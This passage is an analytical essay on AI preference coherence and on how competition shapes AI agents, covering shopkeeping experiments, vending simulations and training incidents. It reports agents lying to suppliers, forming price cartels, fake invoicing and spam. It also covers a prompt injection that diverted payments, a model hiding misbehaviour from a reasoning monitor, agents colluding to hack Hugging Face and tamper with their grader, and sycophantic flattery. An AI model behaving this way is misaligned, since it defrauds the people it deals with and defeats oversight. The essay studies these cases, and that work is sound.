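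The newer study's results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, who found the fewest circles in the largest models, because the newer study tested only models with at most 35 billion parameters. The statistical model in *Utility Engineering* also allows more noise for some outcomes than for others, which could explain some broken rules, though not a circle like GPT-OSS 20B's.

### Other ways to be inconsistent

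Irrelevant details can change a model's choices even when its preferences aren't circular. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models answered immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The table shows scores for five of them, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Avoids circles | Treats identical options alike | Ignores an added inferior option |
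|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

Every model reliably chose the investment with a higher return and lower risk. But when both options were the same investment, Claude 4.6 Sonnet nearly always picked the same label. This costs its user nothing when the options are identical, but it could matter when they are close in value, since a seller might win the sale by getting its product listed in the right place.

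The last column covers a test in which the researchers added a third investment that was worse than both of the others, which should not affect the choice between those two. A score of 0.12 means the odds of choosing one over the other changed by a factor of about 15, while a score of 0.92 means they changed by about 17 percent. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models, did best. But its preferences were so weak that its odds had little room to change, while Gemma's preferences were the strongest of the 12. A model can therefore score higher partly because its preferences are weak.

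In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) challenge the claim that coherence grows with scale. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A model that would rather save a forest than fund a museum, for example, should still choose the forest if the plan would save more of the forest's wildlife. The researchers compared all seven versions of 100 outcomes with 30 other outcomes, and counted how often each improvement left a model at least as likely to choose the outcome.

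| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 72% | 74% |
| GLM-4.5 | 80% | 71% |

The mid-sized GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, and the small Llama 3.1 8B passed 60 percent of the time. Letting a model reason before answering usually helped, though it made GLM-4.5 worse. The models could recognize the better version of an outcome, picking it 97 percent of the time on average when they compared two versions directly.

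These results show that a model can have few circles among 500 very different outcomes and still contradict itself when one outcome changes slightly. They don't show that models choose haphazardly, because one small dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure, and the models' choices mostly moved in the right direction. Models did worst on religion and personal freedom, subjects on which their training texts disagree.

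There is also some evidence that larger models are less consistent in how they value present and future rewards. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later. The larger the model, the better its answers fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward t months away falls in proportion to 1/(1 + kt). Suppose k is 0.1. A payment of $1,150 in two months is then worth $958 today, so the model chooses $1,000 now. If both payments are a year further away, the $1,000 is worth about $455 and the $1,150 about $479, so the model chooses the larger one. Once the year has passed, it would switch back to the $1,000, as a present-biased person does. The experiment didn't test whether any model actually reverses its choice in this way, and a model may just answer as people in its training data do.

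### Systematic and random errors

An AI agent can fail by doing the wrong thing every time or by doing something different each time. Suppose a shop's agent should order 100 boxes. If it always orders 110, its error is entirely systematic. If it orders 90 half the time and 110 the other half, its average is right and its error is entirely random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula:

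error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the agent's average result and the right one, and variance measures how much its results differ from one another. Both agents in the example have an error of 100. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as the share of the error that comes from variance. This share is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

Researchers gave models the same questions at least 30 times and measured how the answers varied. Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family answered science questions, and the tests also included coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that was random. Hard questions need more reasoning, but that doesn't fully explain the pattern. Among attempts at the same question, longer ones were about as accurate as shorter ones,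 but a larger share of their errors was random.

Telling models to reason for longer, by contrast, slightly reduced the random share for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a sign that a model is having trouble, while a larger reasoning allowance gives it more chances to catch its mistakes. Averaging ten independent answers also helps, reducing the variance by 90 percent. This is easy with quiz questions but not with actions an agent has already taken, such as sending a payment.

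As Qwen3 models grew, the random share of their errors fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. A rising share doesn't mean that the larger model behaved more randomly overall, because it may have made fewer errors in total.

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Larger | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |

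The larger model is less biased and less erratic, but its error-incoherence is higher because its bias has fallen faster than its variance. Hägele and colleagues saw this in small models they trained to move step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, their knowledge of where to go improved faster than their ability to get there steadily.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is plausible for tasks like theirs, where the right answer is clear and training rewards it. They warn that bias could dominate if training rewards the wrong thing. For example, an agent rewarded for sales might reliably push customers to buy things they don't want. The models in the study are also well behind today's best.

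### Why the tests disagree

GPT-OSS-120B would score well on the measure in *The Hot Mess of AI* because it nearly always gives the same answer when a question is repeated. A trader can still make a Dutch book against some of those answers, because they are inconsistent in a way that shows up only when answers to different questions are compared.

Researchers also treat position bias differently. Wang and colleagues count it as incoherence, while Buchanan and Foster show each pair in both orders and average the results before looking for circular preferences. Claude 4.6 Sonnet can therefore score a perfect 1 for avoiding circular preferences and 0 for treating identical options alike. Similarly, Gemma 4 31B has a single ranking of whom to sacrifice, but its odds of choosing one investment over another change when a worse third option is added.

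Models' stated preferences also depend on the form of the question. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked six models different numerical questions and found that no model's answers implied consistent dollar values. The differences were sometimes large enough to reverse which offer a model preferred. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, found that standard preference tests didn't reliably predict how models behaved in games where their own interests conflicted with the group's, but behaviour in one such game helped predict behaviour in another. A buyer would therefore learn more from watching an agent do similar work than from asking what it prefers.

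Some apparent conflicts between preferences come from mistaken beliefs. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) separates the two by asking a model for its beliefs as well as observing its choices. Even allowing for those beliefs, the models fell short of maximising expected utility.

### What capability has to do with competition

More capable models have fewer circular preferences, but this doesn't show that competition removed them. Developers train larger models with more data and computing power, and a model that understands the options better will confuse them less often. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' preferences also become more alike, and suspect that the cause is overlap in their training data. Both trends could occur even if there were only one AI company.

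Wang and colleagues found a preference in AI models that is hard to explain by commercial pressure. They let models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words or converting temperatures, than for creative work of similar length. This gap was wider in more capable models, even though many customers buy AI to do tedious work. Models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. That preference is easier to connect with competition, because developers train models partly on people's approval. But the researchers had no access to versions of the models from before that training, so they couldn't tell where either preference came from.

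A better test would compare models of similar size and training whose developers faced different pressure from customers. It would also need to show that buyers notice contradictions and switch because of them, or that developers fix contradictions for fear of losing business.

Developers could probably respond if buyers did care. Buchanan and Foster trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B to be nearly indifferent to risk and another to be more cautious, and each version's choices closely matched its target. All 12 models in their main experiment were averse to risk, but the most cautious was nearly four times as averse as the least. Someone who asks an AI to pick her investments could therefore get a different portfolio depending on which company's model she uses, and might never learn that the model made the difference.

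## What competition has done to AI agents so far

Someone who lets an AI choose her investments may never find out what its inconsistencies cost her. Losses are easier to see when an AI agent runs a business, because they appear in the accounts. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an early case. Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of Anthropic's models, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with help from Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat.

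Claudius lost money, largely because its customers, who were Anthropic employees, talked it into bad deals. They persuaded it to hand out discount codes and give some items away. They also started a craze for tungsten cubes, and Claudius bought many of them and sold them for less than it had paid. Yet when someone offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

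One employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff 25 percent off when they made up 99 percent of its customers. Suppose a drink costs the shop $3 and sells for $3.60. With the discount, the customer would pay $2.70, so the shop would lose 30 cents on nearly every sale. Claudius said the employee had made an excellent point and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

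This may have been closer to forgetting than to the time inconsistency it resembles. The shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once, so Claudius worked from notes, and Anthropic says learning and memory were substantial problems. Claudius may have forgotten the lesson, as cardholders do a few months after a late fee. Anthropic also suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If so, the agent was trying both to make a profit and to please whoever was asking, and it tended to put pleasing customers first when they pushed.

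### A better shopkeeper or better rules

By December 2025, the shop's weekly losses had become rare. Anthropic had switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, but it had also changed Claudius's tools and procedures. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, check suppliers' prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It also had to research prices and delivery times before answering requests for new products.

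Anthropic never tested the new model with the old tools, or the old model with the new ones, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The company counts the compulsory procedures among the changes that helped most. That is plausible, because an agent that can see that a cube cost $60 is less likely to sell it for $50, however good its judgement is. The customers' behaviour had also changed, as Anthropic's staff had grown tired of haggling for discounts.

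Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, and it had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Refunding a $4 drink costs the shop $4 of revenue, compared with $1 for a 25 percent discount. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite Cash, not because of it. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

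Both agents remained easy to manipulate. They were about to agree on a price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. After a vote on what to call the chief executive, another employee convinced Claudius that a man named Mihir had been elected chief executive.

Outsiders did more damage when *Wall Street Journal* reporters had a version of the shop in their newsroom. It started with $1,000 and, according to Futurism, went broke buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The same article describes a newer shop, run by Andon Labs' software, that was losing money fast.

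None of these losses removed an agent from the market. Anthropic opened branches in New York and London before the business could reliably make a profit. The losses did lead people to redesign the agent, which is one of the four routes to coherence in Grace's argument. But they mostly put rules and checks around the agent, and did not give it more stable preferences.

### A year at the vending machine

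Andon Labs also runs a simulated vending machine business in which different models face the same conditions. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced the first version and found that every model broke down in some runs. Models forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or went off on long tangents from which they rarely recovered. These breakdowns didn't coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so poor memory doesn't seem to explain them.

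In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its site, and is told that only its bank balance after a year will count. Some suppliers try to exploit it by charging unreasonable prices or going back on their offers. The best models work steadily all year and get good prices by haggling persistently or finding another supplier. An agent can therefore avoid exploitation much as Laibson and Yariv's naive consumer does, by having other traders to turn to.

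Andon Labs says this tests long-term coherence, by which it means staying on task over thousands of messages, but that is closer to reliability. The instructions also give the model a single goal, so the test can't show whether the model would have settled on one by itself.

The table lists each model's average balance from solo runs and Andon Labs' observations of its conduct, as reported in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Models can form price cartels only in the Arena, a version in which several models run machines at the same location.

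| Model | Average balance after a year | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Never colluded, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

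The lies could be elaborate. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the lower figures were its previous distributor's prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

The most successful model was also honest, so making money didn't require dishonesty. The evidence is less clear for the Claude models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model dropped most of its predecessors' deceptive tactics and performed worse. But its reasoning was also about five times as long as Opus 4.7's, so it had to condense its record of events more than twice as often, which alone could explain the lower profits. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 even in solo runs, where it had no rivals to collude with.

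The same traits came and went from one Claude model to the next. Fable 5 returned to deceptive negotiation and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Opus 5 then colluded in every Arena game, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. Steady market pressure would probably not produce this pattern. Changes in how Anthropic trained each model seem a more likely cause.

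Breaking an agreement can also be coherent for an agent whose only goal is money, since it does best when its rivals keep their prices high and it undercuts them. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

The top score has risen quickly, by about $820 a month. It is still far below the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. A model's suspicion of the test can also lower its score. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It had recognised the test, remembered the research paper about it, and suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It placed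 only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices.

### Real customers

In late November 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each start five businesses from scratch. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and no human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The agents had to think of a product, build a website and find paying customers without sending unsolicited messages.

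All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money. Claude's businesses made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203, and Gemini's lost $256. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. It had concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable, but 新智元 reports that Andon Labs thinks it based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data.

If the most profitable agents in this test had replaced the others, the market would have favoured inactivity. A longer test might have favoured the agent that was finding customers. Similarly, in Alchian's example of travellers leaving Chicago, a parked car would have used the least petrol over a short enough journey, even though only the travellers who happened to pick the right road kept going.

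An earlier test without the ban on unsolicited messages went worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them. It then invoiced strangers for $12,431 of work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers and sent them spam. Almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time, in one case for over 40 hours in a row.

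The owners paid about $360 for the agents' purchases and $2,800 for the computing the agents ran on. So a firm that sells access to a model can make money from an agent that loses money for its owner.

### Agents that shop

In December 2025, Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees in *Project Deal*, partly to find out whether stronger models would have an advantage. Each participant had $100 and told Claude beforehand what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then did all the negotiating. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the stronger models got better prices, and people with weaker agents didn't know they were losing out.

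This affects whether buyers' choices will lead to better agents. A customer who doesn't know that her agent got a poor price has no reason to replace it. The employees worked in the same office and could have compared their results, but most shoppers never find out what a stranger's agent would have paid.

Sellers can also exploit weaknesses in shopping agents. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, so responding quickly was 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as making a better offer. Competition between sellers protects buyers only if they compare offers, so an agent that accepts the first one loses much of that protection.

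The Microsoft researchers also had some sellers try to manipulate the buyer's agent, using tactics that ranged from fake credentials to hidden instructions meant to take it over. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these tactics, while hidden instructions led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the dishonest sellers.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah and colleagues, 2025) used a mock online shop where researchers could randomly change each product's position, price and labels. All the models favoured products in the top row, but they favoured different columns. They were less likely to choose products labelled "sponsored" and more likely to choose products the shop endorsed. A product could gain substantial market share when another AI made small changes to its description to suit a particular model. The position effect resembles what Buchanan and Foster found when they offered Claude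 two identical investments, but a shop can charge for the favoured position.

Dark patterns like Amazon's cancellation pages work on agents too. In *DECEPTICON*, a late-2025 test with 700 web tasks, dark patterns steered agents to the outcome the designer wanted in over 70 percent of tasks, compared with 31 percent for people. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer were more susceptible. Better models released since then may be more resistant, but this result is a reason not to assume that capability alone will protect an agent's owner.

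### Protecting an inconsistent owner

An agent can still help its owner with some kinds of inconsistency. The naive Amazon Prime customer kept putting off cancelling if it took more than 75 cents' worth of effort. Asking an agent to cancel might take less effort than that, in which case she would ask today. An agent can also remember a subscription she has forgotten.

An obedient agent is less help to someone who changes her mind. Suppose a gambler tells her agent to stop after she has lost $100, then tells it to continue once she has lost the money. An obedient agent places the next bet, which makes her reversal easier because she doesn't even have to open the betting site. An agent that held her to her plan would be a commitment device, but it would have to refuse an instruction from the person paying for it. A rival could win her business that evening by selling her an agent that did as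 she asked.

Agents that protect their owners can also make things worse for everyone else. In Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example, where avoiding $20 of extras took $10 worth of inconvenience, hotels could keep hiding the price of extras only if more than 50 percent of guests overlooked the extras. An agent that can book cheaper parking in seconds might reduce the inconvenience to $1, and hotels could then keep hiding the price if just over 5 percent of guests overlooked the extras.

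Suppose 30 percent of guests have no agent and overlook the extras. Without agents, that share is too small to keep the extras hidden, and everyone pays $100. If the other 70 percent get agents, hidden charges become sustainable and the price of a room is

100 − 0.3 × 20 = $94

A stay costs each guest with an agent $95, including $1 of inconvenience, and each guest without one $114. The hotels make no extra profit, and guests without agents pay for the discount that guests with agents get. This would change if nearly everyone had an agent, or if hotels found extras that agents also overlooked.

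When an agent makes a mistake, its owner usually bears the loss. Anthropic both owned the shop in Project Vend and trained the model, so it had a direct reason to fix what went wrong. The developer of a shopping agent loses money only if the agent's owner notices the mistake and stops using the agent or asks for compensation.

### Selection in a simulated market

In all of these tests, an agent that lost money ended with a low balance. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* instead replaced agents that went bankrupt. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the same piece of arithmetic with five-digit numbers each round. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. Each replacement received a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

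Every agent started with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500, so an agent that was right with probability a gained an average of

100 − 500 × (1 − a)

per round. It needed to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. The first agents were right 37 percent of the time, which at an average loss of 215 a round would bankrupt them in about five rounds. In the other market, mistakes were free but each token, the word fragment in which models write, cost 1 unit. There an agent broke even only if it used no more than 100 tokens, whatever it answered. A third group had no payments at all, and the researchers removed two agents at random each round.

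| Market | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, round 25 | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy fell in the second market, although agents weren't paid to give wrong answers. Working through a sum takes tokens, so prompts that kept the model's output short survived. One late prompt included the instruction "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent alive at the end descended from a single founder. The agents couldn't have been scheming, because they never learned the payment rule, how well they had done or that bankruptcy was possible.

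The rise in accuracy without any payments could be due to chance, or rewording a prompt may tend to make it more thorough. Even so, the agents that faced fines ended up significantly more accurate than those in the random-removal group, so selection did raise accuracy in the first market. In the second market, selection had to overcome any tendency toward thoroughness, which makes the collapse more striking.

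This experiment is the clearest demonstration so far that competition can change AI agents without anyone intending it. It didn't measure coherence. Agents that are right 94 percent of the time agree with one another on most questions, but that agreement reflects reliability at arithmetic. The experiment also rewarded only one thing at a time. A real customer who got nine wrong answers in ten would soon leave, so the danger is greater where nobody checks the work.

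Other experiments have rewarded agents for winning customers. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou had small language models compete to sell products, win votes or attract attention online, then trained them on the messages a simulated audience preferred. The training changed the models' weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour, so its effects persisted. Sales rose by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing by 14 percent. On social media, a 7.5 percent gain in engagement came with nearly three times as much disinformation. El and Zou didn't test whether the models' goals had become more coherent, and the increase in deception doesn't show that they had become less so, because a seller can exaggerate consistently.

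*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* describes two further results of this kind. Zonghao Ying and colleagues let agents that bid for contracts rewrite their own instructions, and the agents learned to win more contracts by misrepresenting their abilities. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a game of giving over ten generations. The most successful half of each generation survived and advised the next. Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, while those built on GPT-4o became less so under the same rules, so the effect of selection can depend heavily on the underlying model.

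In the model of Brennan and colleagues, copies inherit what an agent has learned about when to complete its task and when to follow a rule of conduct. The environment rewards one or the other in each generation. Their formula for the cost of getting the balance wrong shows how weak the pressure can be. If the environment rewards the task a share q of the time and the agents choose it a share f of the time, the growth they lose per generation is

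q ln(q/f) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − f))

When q is 80 percent, agents that choose the task 90 percent of the time lose about 4 percent per generation. Agents that choose it 82 percent of the time lose only about a tenth of a percent, so selection would take a long time to correct their error.

Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks and found that the training target and how much past experience a network retained affected whether it learned the intended behavior. They don't claim that deployed language models learn the same way, and they didn't measure coherence either. So none of these experiments tested whether selection makes AI agents more coherent.

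### What developers train, release and hold back

AI developers decide which agents have successors and make many of those decisions during training. Brennan and colleagues describe an experiment in which models that had learned to exploit flaws in coding tests later misbehaved in unrelated safety tasks. In another experiment, researchers penalised a model for misbehaviour visible in its written reasoning. Under enough pressure, the model learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping.

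Rewards for performance may also have led to an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. About 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone on a cybersecurity task, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Brennan and colleagues, an independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. It also found that some agents refused or held back. The incident can't show how the agents came to behave this way.

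Training can also favour responses that win users' approval. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened other signals that limited flattery. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

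This is perhaps the best real example of selection for something other than coherence. Users preferred the flattering answers when they judged them one at a time, but objected to the model that resulted. StubHub's practice of showing fees at the end of a purchase did well in a similar test, because visitors who saw the fees late spent more, but that practice lasted for years. Flattery was easier to notice than a late fee, and people could post examples online, so a model that flattered users less might have survived.

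Developers also hold models back. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

OpenAI would not have waited if it simply released whatever would sell soonest. But waiting may also have been good business, because few firms would want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. Either way, OpenAI was not selecting for coherence, since a model can deceive people while pursuing a stable goal. Such a model would worry a safety team more than one whose goals kept changing.

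Buyers have reasons to care about reliability. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake about 90 percent of the time, but a hundred steps only 37 percent of the time. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build or run AI agents, and reliability was their biggest difficulty. They mostly dealt with it by keeping the work short. In 68 percent of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. An agent that takes so few steps on its own has little opportunity to contradict itself, so its owner has little reason to pay for a more consistent one.

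A simulated year of Vending-Bench costs $810 in computing fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. These fees reduce Astra's average lead from nearly $1,100 to about $380, which is small compared with the variation between runs. A buyer who looked only at the accounts could reasonably choose either model, even though only Sol lied to its suppliers.
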